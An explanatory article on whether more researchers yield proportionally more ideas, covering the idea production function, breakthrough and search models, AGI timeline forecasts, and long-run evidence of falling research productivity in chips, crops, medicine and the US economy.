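# Research productivity in AI: whether more researchers yield proportionally more ideas

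## How the output of research depends on its inputs

Research productivity is a field's proportional rate of progress divided by its research effort. Economists have long studied it in farming, medicine and semiconductors, mainly to explain why economies grow. It has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because research there is expanding very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The companies have also begun to use their own AI systems for some of this research.

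Whether ten times the people or money would produce ideas in AI research ten times as fast depends on what counts as an idea, and on whether "fast" refers to the current pace of work, the time until a particular goal, or how far the field eventually gets.

### What counts as an idea

In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) treats an idea as a set of instructions that could be written as a string of ones and zeros. Any number of people can use the same instructions at once, which is not true of a machine or an hour of work. A chip maker that builds a second factory needs new equipment and workers but can reuse the old design. By the same logic, a second team that independently works out the same design adds nothing to the stock of ideas.

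Some ideas make far more progress possible than others. A conceptual advance is a new method or principle that allows improvements the old approach could not reach, rather than a refinement or larger version of an existing method. The open-source chess program Stockfish is a small example. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tracked how much less computing power Stockfish needed to play at the same strength as its developers improved it between 2013 and 2024. Progress came mostly in small steps, with one conspicuous jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. Neural networks were decades old by then, so much of the research behind the jump had happened outside computer chess.

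Refinements can run into a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a calculation on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, further work can make it at most twice as fast.

Nobody has a direct count of ideas, let alone of conceptual advances, so researchers use proxies. Papers are the most obvious one, but it is unclear whether they measure research input or output. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) counts publications as an input to medical research, though other economists had counted them as an output. Economists also use patents as both, and Erdil and colleagues point out that patent numbers respond to changes in intellectual property law that may have little to do with research.

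Efficiency gains are closer to what people want from research, but inferring them requires a model, and the result can depend heavily on which model is used. Erdil and colleagues describe two estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978. The estimate based on official output figures is 3.6% a year, but it falls to roughly zero if China was already producing more in 1978 than those figures show. Software is harder still to measure because the same innovation may save a lot of computation on large problems and very little on small ones. A single efficiency number averages over these differences, and it cannot distinguish one conceptual advance from a hundred refinements with the same total effect.

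Bloom and colleagues ask "What are the units of ideas?" and answer with a convention, choosing units so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. One idea is then, on average, a fixed percentage improvement. They concede that, on this definition, their paper is really about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

### The idea production function

Growth models from around 1990 assumed that a constant number of researchers could sustain a constant rate of growth forever. In such a model, twice as many researchers means twice the growth rate, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this prediction, and proposed a modified model. In words, the percentage growth of a technology depends on how much effort goes into research now and on how much progress researchers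 have already made. In symbols:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop. E is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The two exponents determine how research output changes with A and E.

The crowding exponent, lambda (λ), measures how much research progress immediately speeds up when effort rises. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because the extra researchers partly duplicate or hinder one another's work. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

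There is no agreed value for λ. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled existing estimates and found an average of around 0.2, which would mean very heavy crowding. They also found some publication bias, and higher values in studies that measure effort by labour. The estimates vary widely, so 0.2 is a poor guide to any particular field. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark, partly because they measure effort as research spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less able, lower-paid researchers. They use 0.75 as a check, and mention work that allows for a λ above 1 because researchers may help one another. They also expect crowding to be worse when a field doubles within a year than when it doubles gradually, so a value estimated from slow growth may overstate the returns to a sudden expansion.

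The difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast proportional progress gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate a given team can achieve. If β is 0, progress gets no harder, and the formula reduces to the older models.

β reflects two opposing forces. Past discoveries give researchers better tools and knowledge, but researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, leaving harder ones for later. Jones expresses the net effect with a different exponent, φ (phi), which equals 1 minus β and applies to the absolute amount of new technology instead of its percentage growth. If β is 0.5, φ is also 0.5, so each researcher adds more in absolute terms as the technology improves, but less as a percentage of what already exists. Ideas can therefore "get harder to find", in the sense that β is above zero, even in a field where old discoveries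 help researchers make new ones.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by effort, which in this model equals θ × E^(λ−1) × A^(−β). Bloom and colleagues find that it has fallen almost everywhere they looked. In the model, the fall could have two causes. Research productivity falls when A rises, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, and when E rises while λ is below 1. For example, if a field with a λ of 0.5 doubled its staff, its research productivity would immediately drop by 29%, even though ideas had not become harder to find.

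The ratio of the two exponents, λ/β, is the return to research, or r. It governs what happens when effort keeps growing. Suppose a technology grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant too, so the growth in E^λ has to offset the decline in A^(−β) exactly. That requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of A. Dividing both sides by β gives:

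growth rate of A = r × growth rate of effort

If r is 0.5 and effort rises by 10% a year, the technology improves by about 5% a year. If effort then levels off, progress continues but slows, because the same number of people face harder and harder problems.

### Three meanings of "proportional"

The three readings of the question can differ greatly. Suppose a field with a constant workforce would reach some technological target in ten years, but its workforce suddenly doubles. The newcomers are as good as the people already there and have everything they need to do their work.

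Doubling the workforce immediately multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Solving the equation, as Erdil and colleagues do, shows that with constant effort A^β rises by the same amount every year, and that this amount is proportional to E^λ. The doubling therefore multiplies the yearly increase by 2^λ and divides the waiting time by 2^λ. The difficulty exponent β affects how far away the target is, but it doesn't change this factor, because the figure of ten years at the present size already includes its effect.

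| Crowding exponent λ | Immediate speed-up from doubling | Years to a ten-year target with twice the effort | Years with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

Ten times the effort makes ideas come ten times as fast only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, they come about three times as fast, so a decade of work still takes only a little over three years.

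In the long run, a field with twice the workforce will have technology 2^r times as good as it would otherwise have had at the same date. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and the technology starts at a level of 1. If the original workforce adds 0.1 a year, it reaches level 2 in ten years, while a doubled workforce adds 0.2 a year and reaches it in five. After a century the levels are 11 and 21, a ratio of 1.9, which is close to the eventual ratio of 2. If β is 3 instead, the doubled workforce still reaches level 2 in five years rather than ten, but its lead after a century is only 26%, because further improvements become much harder as the technology advances.

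The two workforces' rates of technological growth converge over time. When β is 1, after a hundred years the smaller workforce improves its technology by 0.91% a year and the larger by 0.95%. Jones derives the same kind of result for a whole economy: moving a larger share of people into research permanently raises the level of technology but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. A single expansion of research effort, however large, speeds up progress temporarily and creates a lasting lead, but permanently faster growth requires effort itself to grow faster.

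Over a long period of steady growth, dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort gives r, but not λ. A field with λ and β both at 1 and a field with both at 0.5 have the same r and the same steady growth, but doubling the workforce cuts the time to reach a ten-year target to five years in the first and 7.1 years in the second. To tell them apart, researchers need data from periods when the growth rate of effort changes. Erdil and colleagues calculate that even with perfect measurements, determining θ, λ and β takes at least four observations of the technology, along with the effort between them.

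### Applying the model to AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. During training, software runs the model on examples or tasks and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the results. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Studies of AI usually use it as a proxy for A. In a simple version from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

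Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas, as opposed to training the final model or serving users. It takes up most of the computing budget for research and development. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts its share at 90% for OpenAI in 2024, with final training runs taking the other 10%. Research effort in AI therefore combines people, experimental compute and, lately, AI systems that do research. A company that hires ten times as many researchers but buys no more chips raises its research effort less than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that better software may not make experiments much cheaper to run, in which case a model based only on researchers' labour would overstate how fast progress can be.

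Spending ten times as much does not produce ten times the research effort either, because a rush to hire drives up salaries and the last person hired may be less productive than the average one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in spending, but they know of no ready-made price index for AI research, where computing prices fall quickly and wages do not.

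Estimates of research output are no more certain than those of its inputs. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. These figures measure different things, and for the same growth in research effort, the higher one implies a return to research more than five times as large as the lower one does.

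## Models in which breakthroughs arrive by chance

The idea production function describes progress as a smooth flow. That suits a long series of small refinements, but conceptual advances tend to arrive suddenly and at unpredictable times. Economists therefore also use models in which research effort changes the odds of a breakthrough. Some of these models explain why ideas get harder to find, which is an assumption in the idea production function.

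### Waiting for one breakthrough

The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published the best-known version, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, in 1992. Firms in their model compete to make the next innovation, which could come at any moment. Research effort sets the arrival rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that the innovation occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If the arrival rate is a constant h per year, then:

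chance of a breakthrough within t years = 1 − e^(−h × t)

If breakthroughs arrive independently at a constant average rate of h per year, they follow a Poisson process, and the average wait for the next one is 1/h years. In the simplest version of the model, h is proportional to the number of researchers, E, so the crowding exponent λ is 1. If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, h is proportional to E^λ, with λ below 1.

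Suppose breakthroughs in a field arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the average wait is ten years. Ten times as many researchers cut the average to one year if λ is 1, and to 3.2 years if λ is 0.5. The smooth model gives the same figures for a ten-year target, but here they are only averages. With its original number of researchers, the field has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in the first year and a 14% chance of still having none after twenty. Past failure doesn't change the arrival rate, so after ten years without a breakthrough, the average remaining wait is still ten years.

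When breakthroughs are few, luck can easily hide the effect of effort. Suppose two isolated fields pursue the same breakthrough, and one has ten times as many researchers as the other. If λ is 0.5, the smaller field still gets there first 24% of the time. Having few breakthroughs also makes it hard to estimate an arrival rate from history. With four past breakthroughs, the standard error is about half the estimate, and reducing it to a tenth of the estimate takes about a hundred breakthroughs.

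In Aghion and Howitt's model, each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and researchers then compete to make the next one. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which innovations arrive, and so permanently doubles the average growth rate. Jones's 1995 objection, that growth had not risen as the number of researchers did, applies to this prediction but not to the model's account of how long a single innovation takes to arrive.

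### Several breakthroughs in sequence

An ambitious goal may need several breakthroughs, each of which makes the next one possible. If it needs three, and each takes an average of 10 years, the average total wait is 30 years. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over the three waits, so the standard deviation is 17 years rather than 30.

Researchers also need time to test a new method and learn to use it. Some of that time does not shrink when the field grows, for example because an experiment has to finish running. The table therefore adds a fixed two years after each breakthrough.

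| | Original effort | Ten times the effort, λ = 0.5 | Ten times the effort, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for one breakthrough (years) | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Three breakthroughs in sequence | 30 | 9.5 | 3 |
| With two years of testing and absorption after each | 36 | 15.5 | 9 |
| Overall speed-up | | 2.3 | 4.0 |

With λ at 0.5, the fixed delays reduce the speed-up from 3.2 to 2.3. The delays matter more when extra researchers are fully effective, because the wait for a breakthrough then shrinks to three years while testing and absorption still take six. No amount of effort could bring the total below six years, so the speed-up can never exceed six.

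The wait for an idea also depends on which earlier ideas it requires. In the blog post *Adding cooks to the broth*, Anders Sandberg considers an idea that builds on two earlier ones, each of which takes ten years to arrive on average. If either is enough, the third idea becomes possible after an average of five years. If it requires both, the average is fifteen.

In Sandberg's main example, a goal such as AI needs ten key ideas within ten years, and each researcher has an average of 0.09 of these ideas a year. A lone researcher has about one chance in 24 million of reaching the goal, ten researchers have a 41% chance, and twenty have a 98% chance. Adding researchers therefore improves the odds of an unlikely project far more than proportionally, but barely improves them once the project is already likely to succeed.

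This result depends heavily on Sandberg's assumptions that ideas arrive independently and that a large team has no overheads. If λ were 0.5 rather than 1, ten researchers would have only about 3.2 times as many ideas as one, and their chance of meeting the deadline would be 0.07% instead of 41%.

### Searching for something better

The Poisson model takes the arrival rate as given, while search models derive it from how researchers look for improvements. Each attempt is a random draw from a range of possible results, such as the yields of new crop varieties, and a result counts only if it is better than all the previous ones. Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev developed such a model for applied research in the 1970s. Kortum used the same idea in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) to explain the growth of a whole economy.

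If researchers have a fixed target, such as a yield 20% above today's best, every draw has the same chance of reaching it. Making ten times as many draws a year then cuts the average wait to a tenth, as in the Poisson model with λ = 1. But if they always aim to beat the current record, every success makes the next one harder.

The number of records follows a simple rule. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, illustrates it with daily temperatures in Palo Alto. If the days are independent and drawn from the same distribution, each of K days is equally likely to be the hottest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/K. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in n draws:

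1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n) + 0.58

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The rule holds for any continuous distribution because it depends only on the ranking of the results, not their size. Every tenfold increase in the number of draws adds about 2.3 records, so researchers make about as many record-breaking discoveries between the tenth and hundredth attempts as between the thousandth and ten-thousandth.

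The amount by which each record beats the last depends on the distribution's upper tail, which determines how common exceptionally good results are. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a thin tail, a result becomes ten times as rare with every 2.3 units of added quality. Results become rare much more slowly in a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail. With an exponent of 2, a result ten times as good is only a hundred times as rare.

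| Number of draws | Expected records, any continuous distribution | Expected best, normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Expected best, exponential (mean 1) | Expected best, Pareto (minimum 1, exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |

Under the exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in draws adds the same 2.3 units to the best result, so the percentage improvement shrinks. Going from 10 draws to 100 improves the best result by 77%, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 improves it by only 31%. Under the Pareto distribution, each tenfold increase multiplies the best result by about 3.2, however many draws researchers have already made.

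In the Pareto case, the best result grows, apart from chance, as the idea production function describes, with λ equal to 1 and the difficulty exponent β equal to the exponent of the tail. A tail exponent of 2 means a return to research of 0.5. In the exponential case there is no single β, because proportional progress gets harder at an increasing rate. The return to research is about 0.12 after 1,000 draws and keeps falling. Two fields with equally able researchers and no duplicated work could therefore still differ greatly in how much progress ten times the effort would eventually produce.

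The gains from a sudden expansion fade over time. Suppose a field's workforce grows tenfold after fifty years at a constant size. In the first year after the expansion, the field can expect about nine times as many records as it would have had otherwise. The ratio falls to six over the first decade and 3.5 over the first fifty years, because the larger workforce uses up the easy improvements sooner. Any surge should therefore appear early. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change in the pace of records on two public tests of AI training methods, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, although language models had contributed to the records.

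Kortum wanted to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In a search model, the number of record-breaking draws each year depends on the percentage growth in the total number of draws. If research employment grows at a steady rate, so does that total, and the number of records each year stays the same. With a Pareto tail, each record is on average the same percentage improvement, so productivity grows at a constant rate. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws would add a constant amount to productivity each year, so its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

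### Recombining old ideas

Kortum's explanation works only if the distribution of possible ideas has a fat tail, which nobody has shown. Jones avoided this assumption by treating new ideas as combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three-quarters have done so in recent decades.

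Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, had built a model of this process. It resembles an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates existing plant varieties to create new ones. Ten varieties can form 45 different pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Each successful cross also becomes available for further crosses. The possibilities grow much faster if a recipe can contain any number of ingredients. N ingredients then give 2^N recipes, because each ingredient is either in or out. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes, and three hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

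Potential ideas are so abundant in these models that finding candidates is no longer the obstacle. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn them into usable ideas. The newsletter article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that combinatorial models predict a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion, much like the historical record of income per person. That resemblance is weak evidence for recombination in particular, since many self-reinforcing processes produce a similar curve.

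Jones combined Weitzman's recipes with Kortum's search. Each recipe is a draw from a distribution, and researchers look for the best one. If the distribution is exponential, the quality of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes. Once researchers have evaluated N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to N. Doubling the number of evaluated ingredients therefore doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of evaluated ingredients grows by 3% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe, even though the distribution has a thin tail.

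Sustained growth in Jones's model still requires a growing number of researchers, because the number of ingredients evaluated follows the same kind of production function as technology did in the previous section. In the simplest case, ten times the researchers evaluate new ingredients ten times as fast. The eventual gain is also tenfold if the distribution has an exponential tail, but with a normal distribution the best recipe improves only with the square root of the number of ingredients, so ten times as many ingredients make it about 3.2 times as good.

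Other tails lead to very different long-run outcomes. If the qualities of recipes follow a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat fatter than an exponential one, steady growth in the number of ingredients makes progress accelerate without limit. If they follow a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is thinner, the best recipe improves by only a constant amount each year. Combinatorial growth alone is therefore not a reason for optimism or pessimism, because the outcome also depends on how rare very good combinations are.

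Patent records provide an indirect test of Kortum's and Jones's models. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas. In Jones's model, the flow has to rise to keep growth constant, because each new idea is a smaller improvement relative to what already exists. The United States granted about 40,000 patents to its own inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law could account for part of the increase, so Jones also looks at patents whose text is unlike that of earlier patents but related to that of later ones. The yearly number of these "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. The evidence favours a rising flow, but not the smooth exponential rise in Jones's model.

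A more basic objection is that researchers cannot evaluate 2^N recipes. Suppose a laboratory has twenty ingredients and can test a thousand recipes a year. Testing every recipe would take more than a thousand years, and a twenty-first ingredient would double the time. If the laboratory grew tenfold, it could test 10,000 recipes a year. With exponential draws, this would raise the expected quality of the year's best recipe from 7.5 to 9.8. Testing all million or so would give 14.4. The thin tail again determines the return, because the number of tests now grows only in proportion to the laboratory's size.

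Jones replies that most combinations can be rejected immediately. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most of them are like "chicken ice cream", and chess grandmasters often find the best move without considering most of the legal ones. In the simplest version of the model, the number of new ideas that beat the existing best is constant per researcher, so researchers could manage the workload if they had to study only those ideas. But this assumes that they can recognise promising recipes before testing them. New ingredients are valuable when judgement is reliable, because each one makes many new recipes possible. If researchers need an experiment to tell a good recipe from a bad one, the capacity to run experiments limits progress, and making candidates easier to generate adds little.

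A conceptual advance is more like a new ingredient than a new recipe, because it allows improvements that the existing ingredients did not. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether combining existing ideas crowds out fundamentally new ones or whether a growing supply of combinations can sustain progress. In Jones's model, combining ideas and adding new ones go together, because researchers evaluate every recipe as new ingredients arrive. In practice, researchers have to divide their time between the two, and a field could produce many useful combinations for years while adding few ingredients.

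### Forecasting AI by counting trials or insights

Some forecasters have applied models of this kind to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The most detailed attempt is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Davidson considers what probability of AGI would be reasonable for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since learned only how much effort went into it and that it had not yet produced AGI. This setup deliberately excludes knowledge of what AI systems can do.

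Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event whose probability is unknown. After N failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2). If each year since 1956 is a trial, then after 64 failures the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejects this because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year.

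Davidson's main change is a lower starting probability, based on how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded. The central value is 1/300 for the first year. After 64 years without success, this falls to 1/364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting values of 1/1000 and 1/100 give 1.5% and 9%, so the result depends largely on a number that Davidson describes as highly subjective.

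A second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, instead of a calendar year, so going from 100 to 101 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. Davidson derives this from Jones's production function by also assuming that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. This is close to the rule for records, because in both cases the expected number of successes depends on the logarithm of total effort.

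If total researcher-years grow by 4.3% a year, which Davidson takes as typical of research fields, there are about four trials a year. At 11%, Davidson's estimate for AI, there are more than ten. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, a smaller proportional increase than in the number of trials. This is mainly because the faster growth also applies to the past, so there have been more failed trials since 1956, which suggests that the problem is harder.

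A third version, which counts 1% increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system to date, gives 15%. Davidson's overall estimate, averaged over versions, was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

The report also considers AGI as a set of separate achievements. If it requires several, success in the first few years becomes very unlikely, and the yearly chance starts low and then rises. Davidson keeps the probability for the first hundred years roughly fixed, so a lower probability in the early years means a higher one later. The estimate for 2036 then rises slightly, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two. If ten steps must happen in sequence, the probability shifts even later. These results follow from holding the hundred-year probability fixed and assuming nothing about how many steps researchers had already completed, so they do not show that needing more breakthroughs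 brings AGI closer.

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, compiled a historical list of the major insights behind modern AI and who discovered them, and built an interactive model around it. Users guessed what share of the necessary insights had already been discovered, and the model calculated how long the rest would take. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a forum post about a later revision, the group assumed that AI progress depends on accumulating insights that improve performance without using more resources.

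The result depends almost entirely on the user's guess about what share of the necessary insights is already on the list. Suppose the list contains 200 insights and researchers add five a year. If that is half of the total, another 200 remain and finding them will take 40 years. If it is 90%, about 22 remain and finding them will take less than four and a half years. Historical data can help estimate the rate, but not the total number of insights needed.

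Other forecasters asked how much computing power AGI would need instead of counting insights. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach from Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and later changed the date to 2040, to Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had a median of 2050. Cotra converted better algorithms into an equivalent increase in computing power. This treats ideas as a continuous quantity, as the idea production function does, and makes no particular breakthrough essential. Davidson used the same approach in a later model.

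### Assumptions about independence, number and variety

Both the counting forecasts and the simpler examples above treat a breakthrough as a distinct event. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial". The incandescent lamp shows why this is a problem. Inventors had patented such lamps about forty years before Edison's commercial version, which was cheaper and lasted longer than many earlier designs. The waiting time therefore depends heavily on whether the first working lamp or Edison's counts as the breakthrough. Davidson answers that the trials need not be literally real, because the method only spreads probability over the total effort that AGI might require. This defends the calculation but leaves the starting probability with little empirical basis.

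Not knowing how many breakthroughs are still needed adds further uncertainty. Suppose a goal is equally likely to need one more breakthrough or five, with an average wait of ten years for each. The average total wait is thirty years, the same as if the goal were known to need three, but the standard deviation is 26 years instead of 17. A plan built around the average would fit neither case well.

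Researchers may also not know how hard a particular breakthrough is. Suppose that, at the present level of effort, the average wait is equally likely to be five years or fifty. The expected wait is then 27.5 years. If ten years pass without success, the harder case becomes much more likely, and the expected remaining wait rises to about 44 years. In a Poisson process with a known arrival rate, the expected remaining wait would not change. Davidson's method treats failure as evidence of difficulty when only one breakthrough is missing. The versions with several missing breakthroughs assume that easy progress on one problem is no evidence of how hard the others are, which Davidson calls "fairly unrealistic".

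Search models also usually assume that draws are independent. Jones acknowledges that recipes with many ingredients in common may have similar results, and suggests treating a block of closely related draws as roughly a single draw. A thousand experiments made up of a hundred groups of ten near-copies would then count as only about a hundred independent draws. With exponentially distributed draws, the expected best result would be 5.2 instead of 7.5.

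The variety of approaches can matter as much as the number of researchers. Suppose ten teams pursue the same breakthrough, and each approach has a 50% chance of being workable. A team using a workable approach has a 20% chance of success. If all ten teams choose the same approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%. If they divide evenly between two independent approaches, the chance is 56%, and if each team tries a different independent approach, it is 65%.

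Doubling the teams to twenty while keeping them all on one approach raises the chance of a breakthrough only from 45% to 49%, which is less than ten teams could achieve with two approaches. Further hiring could not raise it above 50%, because there is an even chance that the approach does not work at all. A constant λ cannot capture this, since the effect of additional researchers depends on what they work on. Publication records are one way to check whether AI research has become more or less varied as it has grown.

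## Long-run studies of research productivity outside AI

The effect of a larger research effort depends on how quickly progress gets harder, and theory cannot settle how quickly that happens. The best-known attempt to measure it is by Bloom and colleagues, who circulated a draft in 2017 and published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They tested the assumption, common in growth models, that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth. They compared research effort with progress over several decades in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy as a whole. Effort rose steeply in almost every case, while progress continued at about the same pace or slowed.

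### How the study measures effort and progress

In most cases, Bloom and colleagues measure effort as research spending divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled workers the budget could have hired. Adjusting for consumer prices instead would overstate the growth in effort, because skilled wages rise faster than prices as a country gets richer. If a laboratory keeps the same 100 researchers while their real pay doubles, its inflation-adjusted spending on salaries doubles even though its effort hasn't changed.

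Dividing research spending by wages also gives less weight to less able recruits if they earn less, but this correction is imperfect. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. Graduate earnings would then understate how much wages have risen for researchers of the same ability, and measured research effort would grow faster than actual effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used national income per person instead of graduate earnings.

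The measure of progress varies by field. For chips it is the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years, or grown roughly 35% a year. For crops it is yield per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. For the whole economy it is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Medicine is different, because US life expectancy has risen since 1950 by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade rather than by a steady percentage. The measures there are the number of new drugs or years of life saved.

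### The results

The chip data cover 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014 their combined research effort rose 18-fold, while transistor counts kept doubling at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Companies such as IBM and Samsung make many other things, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending went into denser chips. Depending on how Bloom and colleagues allocate it, the fall ranges from eightfold to 26-fold.

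US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth declined somewhat. Research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5.1% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds rose 23-fold for both corn and soybeans, and its productivity fell 52-fold for corn and 19-fold for soybeans. The falls are smaller if the measure of research also includes work on crop protection, such as pesticides, which grew more slowly. For cotton, the broader measure turns a fall in research productivity into a rise of 1.3% a year.

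In the pharmaceutical industry, research effort has risen ninefold since 1970, but the number of new drugs approved each year has shown little trend. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues lacked spending figures by disease, so they measured effort by publications. In 1985, each publication of a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. The size of the decline depends heavily on how effort is measured. For all cancers between 1975 and 2006, research productivity fell 4.8-fold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per publication of any kind. Progress in a field can also get easier before it gets harder, as research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

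The evidence from individual companies is the weakest, because sales depend on much besides new ideas and successful companies usually grow more slowly as they mature. Bloom and colleagues compared the research spending of listed US companies with growth in their sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. Among 469 companies with sales data spanning three decades, research productivity fell by 11% a year on average, though it rose at 12% of them. In the published article, they added census data on US manufacturers, whose research productivity fell by 7.8% a year. It still fell by 6.0% a year when they counted scientists directly, so the decline does not depend on measuring research effort as spending divided by wages.

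Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to companies in Germany and China and, according to the technology blog Nintil, found the same pattern. A worldwide shortage of new ideas explains the Chinese result less well, because many Chinese companies could still adopt methods already used elsewhere. But a rapid increase in research spending could still have lowered China's research productivity.

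Bloom and colleagues studied narrow fields as well as the whole economy because of an older defence of constant research productivity. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, so total research could rise while the number of researchers per product stays the same. But research effort rose steeply within single products such as chips and crops, which contradicts this defence. Research productivity also fell 41-fold in the national figures. If growth came entirely from new products, those figures would show constant productivity, even if progress were getting harder within each product.

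Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the whole increase in research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones at a constant rate, though they consider this unlikely. In that case, the productivity of research aimed at conceptual advances could have held steady. The study does not separate the two kinds of research, so it cannot test this directly.

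### Why chips have a high return to research

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but it fell less relative to the progress made, which is the comparison that the difficulty exponent β measures. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts rose about three million-fold while research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. Over a longer period, the economy's research productivity fell 41-fold while its total factor productivity rose only about threefold.

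The values of β in the table come from the 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues, who assume that the crowding exponent λ is 1. The return to research is then 1/β. The last column shows how much better the technology would eventually be if research effort were permanently doubled.

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Return to research | Eventual gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
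| Chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 32-fold |
| Listed companies, by sales, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |
| Cotton seed, 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3-fold |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| Soybean seed, 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 | 1.1-fold |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 | 1.1-fold |
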